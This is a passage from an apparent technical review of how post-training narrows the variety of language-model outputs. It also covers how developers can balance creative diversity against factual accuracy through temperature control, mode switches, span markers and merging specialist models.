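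This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weak evidence for its size. Raters had scored the paired answers as equally correct, but one could still be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may also be more typical. The fit for α also used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't calculate γ by using 0.57 for α.

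A preference for familiar text could also reduce accuracy. If raters can't tell the legend of Kaldi and his goats from the documented history of coffee, they may score the legend higher because it is better known.

### From base model to assistant

To find when variety is lost, Zhang and colleagues also sampled poems from Tülu 3 70B after each stage of its training and calculated output diversity from the poems' average cosine similarity. Diversity fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO.

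SFT removed more than twice as many points of diversity as DPO, which then halved what was left. Bias in preference data can't explain the loss from SFT, because SFT doesn't use preference pairs. Some of that loss may be harmless, since base models sometimes drift off the subject and the measure counts this as diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow answers and can leave them either less varied or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data. Tülu's loss of diversity may therefore depend more on its example answers than on SFT as a method.

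Much of the variety is still in the trained weights. When the researchers asked for five poems at once, each with its probability, diversity stayed at around 30% after every training stage. They call this prompt verbalized sampling. People who compared pairs of outputs from current assistants also rated them as more varied with this prompt. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average rating rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes.

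#### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with four post-trained versions of each. They asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models' answers were fairly close to evenly spread. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, as people do, and by a standard statistical measure most were at least ten times further from an even spread than the base models.

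Next, the models played rock paper scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could see the probability of each move and chose the best reply. A predictable player loses badly against such a program. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| 70B model | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | +71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | +51.0 |
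| Tülu, SFT only | −21.3 | +6.2 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, SFT, DPO and RL | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own post-training | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT and DPO both made the model more predictable, while the final RL stage added little.

West and Potts also held a poetry contest, because a model can be unpredictable in a game without being creative. The base model and two post-trained models, all with 70 billion parameters, each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics. People then made 720 comparisons in total, each judging the poems on originality, pleasantness or overall preference.

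The base model wrote the most original poem on each of the four topics, but it never wrote the most pleasant one and won on overall preference only once. Its winning coffee poem was about adenosine, receptors and synapses, while both post-trained models' best-liked coffee poems were about aroma and the morning. Across the contests, preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08.

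A reward model trained on such preferences would have little basis for rewarding originality, which fits the typicality bias account. But four contests are very few, and because the post-training recipes changed many things at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for accuracy.

A higher temperature won't always restore the lost variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts where every option should be equally likely, models gave the same option in over 94% of calls. On some prompts, the top option's score *z* was more than 14 above the next. Under softmax, a gap of 14 favors the top option over the next by about 1.2 million to 1 at T = 1, and still by about 1,100 to 1 at T = 2. The paper traces this to instruction-following post-training.

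### Similar answers within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of how similar models' answers to everyday prompts are. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models at temperature 1. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average cosine similarity between answers was above 0.8.

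Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Whether 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer unrelated prompts. Even two very different stories about a pig would therefore score higher than that. The current version of the paper acknowledges that random pairs aren't a matched baseline.

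In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer comparison by pairing answers that respond to the same prompt but express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. Answering the same prompt therefore explains much, but not all, of the reported similarity.

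Counting ideas avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that 43 of the original study's models had given to a nearly identical prompt. People might also use the river often, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, but neither team has a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

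Telling models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, made their answers somewhat more varied. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could be due to chance.

Both papers study assistants that have already been post-trained, so neither can show that post-training made their answers similar. Jiang and colleagues list shared pretraining data, alignment and text written by other models as possible causes, but don't conclude which is responsible.

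One of their results is relevant to the reward formula. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from six reward models. The scores agreed less with people's ratings when the answers were of similar quality. If a reward model gives clearly different scores to equally good stories, training will favour the higher-scoring story even though it is no better. But correlations tend to weaken when a test leaves out the very good and very bad answers, so this result alone doesn't show how large the arbitrary differences in score are.

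### Whether accuracy is the cause

None of these measurements shows that training for accuracy makes stories more alike. HARPO's faithfulness-only run nearly halved the model's writing score, but it also shortened the answers and included no creative prompts.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, approached the question without retraining. They applied three methods for reducing hallucination to existing models of 1 to 70 billion parameters:

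- In **chain of verification**, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that check the draft, answers them, and then revises.
- **Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa)** changes the probability of each word by comparing the model's final prediction with one taken from an earlier layer.
- **Retrieval** here adds the three best matches from a collection of coding material to the prompt.

They expected all three to reduce creativity. The table shows the approximate range of changes across models and difficulty levels, compared with the same model without the method.

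| Method | New techniques in code | Varied phrasing in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | −3% to +12.5%, mostly gains | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3%, mostly losses | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, no clear direction | not tested |

The methods had little effect on whether the code worked and followed the rules, or on whether the stories were coherent and met their constraints.

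DoLa might affect facts and fiction differently because of how it calculates probabilities. It discards every word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability, divides each remaining word's final probability by its probability at an earlier layer, and rescales the results. In the earlier coffee-and-pig table, "Yemen" had 85% and "Ethiopia" 8%, so the cut-off is 8.5% and only "Yemen" remains. On the pig line, "tin" had 40%, so the cut-off is 4% and all four materials remain. If the earlier layer gave "tin" and "straw" 20% each and "cheese" and "umbrellas" 30% each, DoLa would raise "tin" from 40% to 45% and lower "umbrellas" from 15% to 11%, making the story a little less varied, much as in the experiment.

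Banerjee and colleagues suspect that DoLa suppresses layers that contribute to creativity. In their tests, activity in early layers was the best predictor of unusual code. When they strengthened the layers most closely linked to creativity and weakened those least linked to it, the model used more new techniques and its code got no worse. This suggests that novelty and code quality, at least, are partly separable inside a model.

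The "creativity" score for stories measures only how little each story repeats itself. It multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word phrases that are unique within the story. It doesn't compare stories with one another, so ten stories about Elara and Liam could all score well.

The paper doesn't report whether the three methods reduced errors in these tests. The retrieved coding tutorials often had little to do with the problems, which may explain why retrieval had no clear effect. Chain of verification has the model write a second draft, and revising without the fact-checking questions might have helped just as much.

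Chain of verification didn't make stories more repetitive, so a method meant to improve accuracy needn't reduce variety. But all three methods leave the weights unchanged, so we can't tell from them what happens when factual examples and stories update the same weights. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same stories and factual prompts, rewarding accuracy on the factual prompts in only one copy, and comparing how varied their stories are.

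Creative writing can also get worse because a developer spends less effort on it. At a town hall for developers on 26 January 2026, a questioner raised complaints that the prose of GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, was unwieldy and hard to read. Chief executive Sam Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). He said the company had put coding and reasoning first, as Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* also reports.

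This is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't show that training for reasoning damaged the model's writing. Giving writing too little data or testing could have produced the same result. The complaints were also about readability, not repeated plots or invented facts.

### Where answers should vary

Giving similar answers is a fault only on some prompts. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides prompts into eight categories by what should differ between two answers to the same prompt.

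| Kind of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die | The number |
| Problem with one checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open-ended design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution |
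| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone and other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The point of view |

The categories are more precise than simply dividing prompts into factual and creative. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" is factual but has many correct answers, so a model that always names Spain gives less variety than it could.

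Jain and colleagues have the model classify the prompt and then add an instruction for that category. The aim is to increase variety only where it is useful. For a story, the instruction is to vary the tone, genre, theme and point of view. For a mathematics problem, it is to vary the method, with a note that there is one correct answer. They report that answers differed more in meaningful ways in the categories where people want variety and stayed the same where they should.

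For example, they plotted answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" on a two-dimensional map. With the added instructions, the answers covered 1.6 to 3.5 times as much of the map, depending on the model. Such maps are a rough guide, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in similar answers.

A model that gives consistent factual answers can still be wrong. The method also depends on classifying the prompt correctly. Jain and colleagues warn that a model could misrepresent historical events if it varied its answer to an encyclopedia question in the wrong way.

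To check the categories, 22 people judged whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs differed in a meaningful way. When language models were told what should vary in each category, their judgments had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority verdict, compared with 0.78 for the usual embedding measure. On creative writing, however, only one of the three language models did better than the embedding measure, and 15 pairs per category are too few to establish which method is best for stories.

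When a question has many correct answers, a model can give more varied answers without losing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling, which here meant asking for 20 answers with their probabilities, on 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers. Ordinary prompts kept producing the same few answers, such as California and Texas. Verbalized sampling produced many more of the states, and nearly all the answers were still correct. These were easy questions, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the model had to go beyond the facts it knows well.

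Developers can also change the training to counteract this narrowing. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods for doing so. DivPO keeps good but rare answers when it selects training data, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. A bonus for rarity works against α, the preference for typical text in the reward formula above.

The same bonus would do harm in a history of coffee, where most of the rare dates are wrong. A developer would therefore have to limit it to prompts that call for invention. Prompts that mix fact and fiction would cause the same problem as they do for FLAME's labels.

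## Switching between factual and creative behaviour in one model

A developer who wants surprising text in stories but not in histories can keep one set of weights and add a signal for the kind of answer wanted. The signal can be a button the user presses, a line in the prompt, a temperature setting or a marker inside the text. On the Elena Marsh prompt, where 80% of users wanted fiction, the optimal model gave 32% of users the wrong kind of answer because it couldn't tell which users wanted fiction and which wanted fact. If a signal were right for 95% of users and the model always obeyed it, only 5% would get the wrong kind. In practice, the signal may be less accurate and the model may not always obey it.

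### Controls that the user sets

In March 2023 Microsoft gave Bing Chat, its search chatbot, three modes called Creative, Balanced and Precise. According to BGR, Microsoft described Creative answers as "original and imaginative" and Precise ones as "factual and concise". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, recommended Creative for generating new content and Precise for factual answers with few conjectures, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes*.

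Bing Chat's modes differed at least partly because of separate training, although they looked like settings of one assistant. Parakhin wrote on 1 March that the modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc.", according to OnMSFT (2023). In *Bing's AI chatbot now has three different conversation styles*, Mok put five questions to each mode and found the modes "pretty inconsistent", though five questions are too few to measure accuracy. Microsoft has since withdrawn the modes.

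When users switch between factual and creative modes with a button, they can leave the model in the wrong mode. A user who forgets to switch back after a story may get conjecture in reply to a medical question. Neither mode suits a request that needs both facts and invention, such as a history of coffee told by a pig on the moon.

A numerical target gives the user finer control. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the user state what share of an answer's claims should be correct. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on biography requests that ended with an instruction to output information at a given confidence level, such as 90%.

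To make the training answers, the researchers had the model write a biography, used GPT-4 to split it into claims, and asked the model whether each claim was true. They used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence in the claim. They then deleted claims, least confident first, until the share of remaining claims that were true, according to Wikipedia, reached a target. For example, a biography might have six true claims and four false ones, with a target of 80%. If the model is least confident in two false claims, then a true one, then another false one, deleting those four leaves five true claims and one false one, or 83% true.

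The table shows how many biographies of 183 new people reached the target.

| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking for accuracy helped only when the model had been trained to respond to such requests. Even then, it missed the 80% target about four times out of five. A fully correct biography also meets the 90% target, so, going by the last row, a user who wants 90% would do better to ask for 100%.

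The control depends on the model's confidence, so it works badly for false claims the model is sure of. The Wikipedia check corrects for this when the researchers build the training set, but there is no such check when a user types a request. A low setting also produces a factual answer with many errors rather than fiction. In a biography with a 50% target, the reader can't tell which claims are wrong.

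### System prompts that the developer chooses

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, build a set of system prompts for creative tasks and draw one at random for each answer, without changing the weights. Their method, SEPO, has a language model propose new prompts and rejects any whose answers fall below a quality threshold. From the rest, it adds the prompt *I* with the highest score:

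score(I) = the smallest D(I, J) over all reference prompts J

*D* estimates how differently the model behaves under two prompts by comparing its token probabilities. A candidate prompt's score is its smallest *D* from any reference prompt, and the reference prompts are the default prompt and those already chosen. Suppose SEPO has already chosen a prompt for fables. A fairy-tale prompt might differ from the default by 0.6 but from the fable prompt by only 0.1, so it scores 0.1. A ship's-log prompt that differs from the default by 0.4 and from the fable prompt by 0.3 scores 0.3, so SEPO chooses it over the fairy-tale prompt.

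SEPO raised a judging model's average diversity rating from 1.92 to 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, across three open models and four tasks, including creative writing and mathematics. Novelty rose from 1.00 to 3.34, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. The gain in novelty is partly due to how it was measured, as distance from a set of ordinary answers, which puts ordinary sampling at the bottom of the scale. It is also partly due to SEPO selecting prompts for departing from the default.

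The random draw doesn't depend on the user's request, so the developer has to decide beforehand which requests go to the ensemble. If a request for a history of coffee went there by mistake, the ship's-log prompt might add an invented captain, and a second attempt might give a different account. The headline scores don't include factual accuracy, so they don't show how much harm such a mistake would do.

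### Letting the model choose its own temperature

Users and developers often can't classify a request in advance, which is a reason to let the model do it. Llama 2's chat models already varied their creative answers more than their factual ones without an explicit signal. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (Dhuliawala et al., 2024) makes the choice explicit by adding a small network, or head, to Llama 3 8B. The head uses the model's internal state to set the temperature, either once for the whole answer or separately for each token.

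Nobody tells the head which temperature is right. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers at different temperatures. A reward model picks the best and worst, except in mathematics, where the known solution decides. Training then favours the temperature τ₊ behind the best answer over the temperature τ₋ behind the worst:

L = −log σ( β · [log P(τ₊) − log P(τ₋)] )

The head, which assigns a probability to each temperature, is trained with the DPO loss applied to pairs of temperatures instead of pairs of answers, without the frozen reference copy of the model. The language model's own weights stay fixed. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the head gives both temperatures the same probability, and it falls to 0.22 when the head gives 40% to the better one and 10% to the worse.

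The researchers trained the head on 2,000 general prompts, 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 requests for stories. It could choose a temperature of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. It learned to choose low temperatures for mathematics, high ones for stories and mostly intermediate ones for general prompts. Within the general set, it chose 0 for a question about the capital of Guinea-Bissau and 1.0 for a story about two bitter rivals.

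The gains over a well-chosen fixed temperature were small. On stories, the head won 58.8% of comparisons with a temperature of 0 but only 52.1% with a temperature of 1.0, and with 1,000 test prompts the latter result is compatible with a draw. In mathematics it won between 50.7% and 51.8%. There was little to gain there because the unmodified model solved 81.6% of the problems at temperature 0 and still 78.3% at 1.0.

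Setting the temperature separately for each token could help with requests that combine strict and free parts. The researchers tested this with stories in which every sentence had to begin with a word starting with "Ab". The head set an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the others. Against a fixed temperature of 1.0, it won 87.8% of comparisons on following the rule, but only 31.5% on story quality. A history of coffee narrated by a pig would need a similar division, with low temperatures for the dates and higher ones for the pig's voice. However, the position of a date is harder to predict than the start of a sentence, and the study did not test factual accuracy in long answers.

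#### Later versions

In *The End of Manual Decoding*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed AutoDeco, which chooses the temperature and top-p for every token. Top-p restricts sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. They trained the heads that choose these settings on worked mathematics solutions with the ordinary token loss, using a smooth cut-off for top-p so that the gradient could pass through it.

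Lowering the temperature reduces the token loss when the model's top word is right, and raising it reduces the loss when that word is wrong. For the earlier model that gave 60% to a wrong birthplace and 40% to the right one, the loss is 0.92 at T = 1, 1.18 at T = 0.5 and 0.80 at T = 2. A head trained on such examples would learn to raise the temperature, but the right birthplace still gets only 45% at T = 2. The researchers found that plain training could lead to unexpectedly large temperatures on uncertain tokens, and they reweighted the loss to limit this.

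AutoDeco raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on four general benchmarks from 46.4 to 49.7, compared with sampling at a temperature of 1. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average rose from 69.0 to 70.2. These benchmarks cover exam questions, code and instruction-following, so they provide little evidence of how AutoDeco affects stories or hallucination.

AutoDeco also gives the user some influence over the temperature. After extra training, a request for low diversity reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, and a request for high diversity raised it to 0.82. When asked for no randomness, the model lowered the temperature only modestly, not to near zero. Wang and colleagues left this feature out of the models they released.

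Two papers from 2026 use learned temperatures during reinforcement learning. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* uses the same reward to train the choice of temperature and the choice of tokens together. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* learns which temperature to use when sampling practice answers, and reports better results than fixed temperatures on five mathematics benchmarks. Both aim to help a model explore solutions to problems with checkable answers, so neither tests a switch between fact and fiction.

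### Why temperature can't remove a confident falsehood

*From Loops to Oops* (2024) tested higher temperatures on Pythia-12B, an older open model, and found that they reduced repetition but led to more hallucinations and fewer correct facts. A low temperature avoids those extra errors, but it strengthens a false answer that the model already prefers, as with the wrong birthplace earlier. For any two tokens, the softmax gives

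pᵢ(T) / pⱼ(T) = [ pᵢ(1) / pⱼ(1) ]^(1/T)

If a model assigns 90% probability to a false birthplace and 5% to the true one, the odds favour the false one by 18 to 1 at temperature T = 1, 324 to 1 at T = 0.5 and about 4 to 1 at T = 2. No temperature makes the true birthplace the more likely of the two. A very high temperature brings the odds close to even, but it also makes every other word in the vocabulary almost as likely, so the sentence becomes incoherent before the model has a good chance of producing the true answer.

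*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured the effect of temperature on errors that Mistral and Qwen models made with high confidence. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82% and 86% of repeated answers contained the same false name. At 0.7, the false name still appeared in 68.4% of answers from Mistral and 72.3% from Qwen, and the correct name appeared in fewer than 7.1% of samples. At 1.0, the false name was less common, but the answers became incoherent rather than accurate. These figures apply to confident errors, not to all hallucinations.

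A temperature of zero doesn't always give the most accurate answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of them. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of temperature. With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the typical gap between the best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst model was more than 70.

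A developer who creates a "precise" mode only by lowering the temperature may get a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses, leaves temperature out of its methods for reducing hallucination because a low setting can't add missing associations to the weights or correct wrong ones.

### Marking creative spans inside an answer

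A marker in the text can change which word a model ranks first, because the model conditions on everything written so far. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses such markers to recover some of the variety that post-training removes. It trains a model to place a start marker where it should write more like a base model and an end marker where it should return to its usual style.

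They make the training answers by letting two models write together, with an existing method called BACo. The base model supplies variety, and its post-trained counterpart, the aligned model, supplies coherence and instruction-following. BACo sends punctuation and formatting to the aligned model. For every other token it looks at entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

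The base model generates the next token when the entropy is above a threshold, and the aligned model generates it otherwise. In the earlier pig example, where "tin" had a probability of 40% and three other materials shared the rest, the entropy is 1.9 bits. In the coffee example, where "Yemen" had 85%, it is 0.8 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, the base model would choose the rocket material and the aligned model would name the country.

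The researchers took 4,000 English writing prompts from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and generated three answers to each. They put markers around the spans from the base model and around spans to which both models gave nearly the same probability. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on these answers with LoRA. The resulting model places the markers itself, so it no longer needs the base model when it answers users.

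#### Effects on stories

The researchers tested five models on story prompts. The first measure in the table is the embedding-based diversity score described earlier. To measure plot diversity, GPT-5 mini represented each story as a graph of its characters, places and events, then estimated how many changes would turn one story's graph into another's, relative to the size of the larger graph. A paraphrase of the same plot scores 0. GPT-5 mini also rated coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the score before and after CreativeInstruct training.

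| Model | Embedding diversity | Plot diversity | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 → 0.458 | 0.366 → 0.545 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 → 0.395 | 0.442 → 0.523 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.250 → 0.295 | 0.416 → 0.483 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.399 → 0.369 | 0.453 → 0.498 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.253 → 0.301 | 0.466 → 0.478 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 |

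Plots became more varied in all five models, and embedding diversity rose in four. Coherence and relevance fell in all five, and relevance fell more, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The abstract says the method doesn't sacrifice quality. Scores from a reward model trained on human preferences about writing fit that claim better, since they rose for four of the models, though Qwen3 32B's fell from 7.39 to 6.32 out of 10.

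Names also became more varied, with the share of proper nouns that were unique among Llama's stories for the same prompt rising from 18% to 37%. Asked for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the ordinary model kept starting with someone waking to "an eerie silence". One of the new model's stories began with the narrator asking a friend in a café about a tornado.

To test what the markers contribute, the researchers also trained each model on the same kind of answers without them. For Llama, this produced most of the gain in diversity, with scores of 0.444 for embeddings and 0.523 for plots. The markers seem to matter more for quality. Without them, Qwen3 8B's coherence fell from 3.47 to 2.38. It isn't clear why the method works as well as it does, because BACo produced less varied stories than the ordinary Llama and Qwen3 8B models by the embedding measure. Sahu and colleagues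 suggest that the trained model generalises beyond BACo's routing rule.

Three annotators compared sets of five short stories from the two versions of Llama, using 50 prompts. They judged CreativeInstruct's stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the diversity result could be due to chance. The annotators agreed with each other about quality less often than they would have by choosing at random, so the researchers left quality out of the human results. The annotators therefore confirmed the gain in creativity on one small model, but not the claim that quality held up.

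#### The risk to factual answers

Sahu and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy. Their only tests outside storytelling are two sets of mathematics problems. After CreativeInstruct training, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 42.4% on MATH and stayed about the same on AMC. Further reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its scores to 45.9% on MATH and 47.8% on AMC. The ordinary model reached 40.9% and 43.8% after the same reinforcement learning. More variety can evidently help a model find solutions, but these problems don't test whether it invents facts, such as a person's birthplace.

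Entropy alone can't separate a free choice in a story from a missing fact in a biography. In the earlier example of Elena Marsh, who is real but obscure, the pretrained model spread 60% of its probability evenly over 100 towns. Its entropy there is about 5 bits, well above the 1.9 bits for the pig's rocket, so any entropy threshold that uses the base model for the rocket would also use it for Marsh's birthplace. A base model is also less likely to decline to answer when it lacks the fact, since declining is mostly a behaviour of post-trained assistants.

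The final model learns where the markers usually go from examples instead of applying the entropy rule directly, and those examples are all responses to writing prompts. In a factual answer, it might place no markers, or place them around dates and names because those were often uncertain in its training data. If a start marker appears before an unfamiliar date, the model may invent a specific one when it would otherwise have been vague or declined to answer.

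To see how serious this is, a developer could measure how often the model opens a creative span when answering factual questions, and the share of false claims inside and outside those spans. The developer could then compare the normal model with a version that can't produce the start marker on fact-based instructions. Blocking the marker would again require a classifier, which would have the same difficulty with prompts that mix fact and fiction.

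## Training separate specialists and combining them

A developer can also use separate copies or parts of the model for factual and creative training. Training on stories then can't change the weights trained on factual text. The developer must later combine these specialists by routing between small add-ons, averaging the weights, or training one student model to imitate several teachers. Most tests of these methods combine skills such as mathematics, code and instruction-following, so they give only indirect evidence about combining creative and factual training.

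### Adapters with a router

In LoRA, the added weights for each original weight matrix W₀ are the product of two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*. A developer can put several of these additions, called adapters, in the same layer. A small network called a router then decides how much each one contributes:

output = W₀x + (α / r) · Σᵢ ωᵢ · BᵢAᵢx

Here *x* is the model's internal vector for the current token, ωᵢ is the router's weight for adapter *i*, and α / r is a fixed scale. The router's weights add up to 1.

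Dou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used such adapters in *LoRAMoE* to protect what a model had learned in pretraining. They first fine-tuned Llama-2 7B in the ordinary way on more and more examples of tasks such as summarising, translating and classifying text. The model got better at most of these tasks and then levelled off, but it got worse at answering trivia questions from memory. After ten million examples, its score on the TriviaQA test had fallen from 52.2 to 30.9.

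The model might only have forgotten how to answer that sort of question. To check, the researchers trained a model on three million other instructions and then on trivia. It scored 13.7 on TriviaQA questions that didn't overlap with the training set, while a model trained on trivia alone scored 36.2. The trivia training clearly hadn't brought the facts back. The researchers call the loss irreversible, which is a strong claim to base on one attempt to reverse it.

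LoRAMoE freezes the original weights and gives each layer six adapters, three for knowledge questions and three for everything else. An extra term in the loss encourages this division:

L_total = L + β · variance(Z) / mean(Z), where Zₙₘ = Iₙₘ · Qₙₘ

Qₙₘ is the total weight the router gives adapter *n* over the tokens of example *m*. Iₙₘ is 1.1 if the adapter and example are of the same type and 0.9 otherwise, and β is 0.1. The paper says this steers each example towards the matching adapters, but the formula as printed does the reverse. The variance is zero when all the products QₙₘIₙₘ are equal, so for examples of equal length the matching adapters would get 45% of the weight and the others 55%, since 1.1 × 45 = 0.9 × 55. The paper's plots show the intended pattern, so the code may differ from the printed formula. Either version would push the two groups of adapters towards different tasks.

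The table shows scores after training on three million examples, which this time included trivia questions.

| Test | Before training | All weights trained | One LoRA adapter | LoRAMoE, no extra term | LoRAMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.2 | 51.1 | 47.8 | 55.3 | 58.1 |
| TriviaQA, no overlap with training | 33.5 | 21.6 | 33.4 | 38.5 | 35.4 |
| Natural Questions, no overlap | 7.8 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
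| Reading comprehension (RACE, high school) | 30.4 | 86.1 | 75.3 | 80.6 | 86.5 |

LoRAMoE kept the model's knowledge and still learned the other tasks, but it is less clear that dividing the adapters by type protected the knowledge. On the two tests without overlap, the version without the extra term did better, so some of the gain on the full TriviaQA set may come from remembering training questions. A single adapter also avoided the large loss on non-overlapping TriviaQA questions, which suggests that much of the protection came from freezing the original weights.

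Dou and colleagues' training data contained no creative writing, and the trivia answers were short. A developer could assign one group of adapters to reporting facts and the other to inventing. Because the router works token by token, it might even use the reporting adapters for the dates in a history of coffee narrated by a pig, and the inventing adapters for the pig's character. Dou and colleagues tested neither idea, nor any model larger than 7 billion parameters.

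### Averaging the weights

If several specialists start from the same model, a developer can average their weights, number by number:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ, where the shares *w* add up to 1

Suppose a model has only two weights, *x* and *y*, which both start at 0. The factual loss is (x − 2)² and the story loss is (y − 2)².

| Model | Weights (x, y) | Factual loss | Story loss |
|---|---|---|---|
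| Starting model | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Factual specialist | (2, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Story specialist | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Even average | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Average with 75% factual | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Both changes added together | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The even average loses a quarter of each specialist's improvement, although the two tasks don't conflict at all. The last row uses a variant called task arithmetic, which adds each specialist's change to the starting model θ₀:

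θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ · (θᵢ − θ₀)

This works perfectly here because each task needs to change a different weight. If both tasks needed to move the same weight in opposite directions, separate training would only postpone the conflict until the merge. For example, if the factual loss were lowest at x = 2 and the story loss at x = −2, both the average and the sum of those values would be x = 0, and the merged model would be back where it started.

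Cohere relied on averaging model weights to build its 111-billion-parameter model. Its technical report, *Command A* (2025), describes six experts trained from the same instruction-tuned model, one each for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual tasks, general long-context tasks, and retrieval-augmented generation (answering from retrieved documents). Cohere averaged the six after SFT, trained six new experts from the result with preference or reinforcement learning, and averaged again. The team chose each expert's share of the average by manual search and found no significant benefit in more complicated merging methods.

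Merging in one expert sometimes made the combined model worse at another expert's field. Cohere looked for this interference by leaving one expert out of the merge at a time, and reduced it by including a little data from other fields in each expert's training. Even small differences in style or formatting between the experts' shared data could cause interference. Story and history experts would differ in style by design, so they might be harder to merge than experts in code and mathematics.

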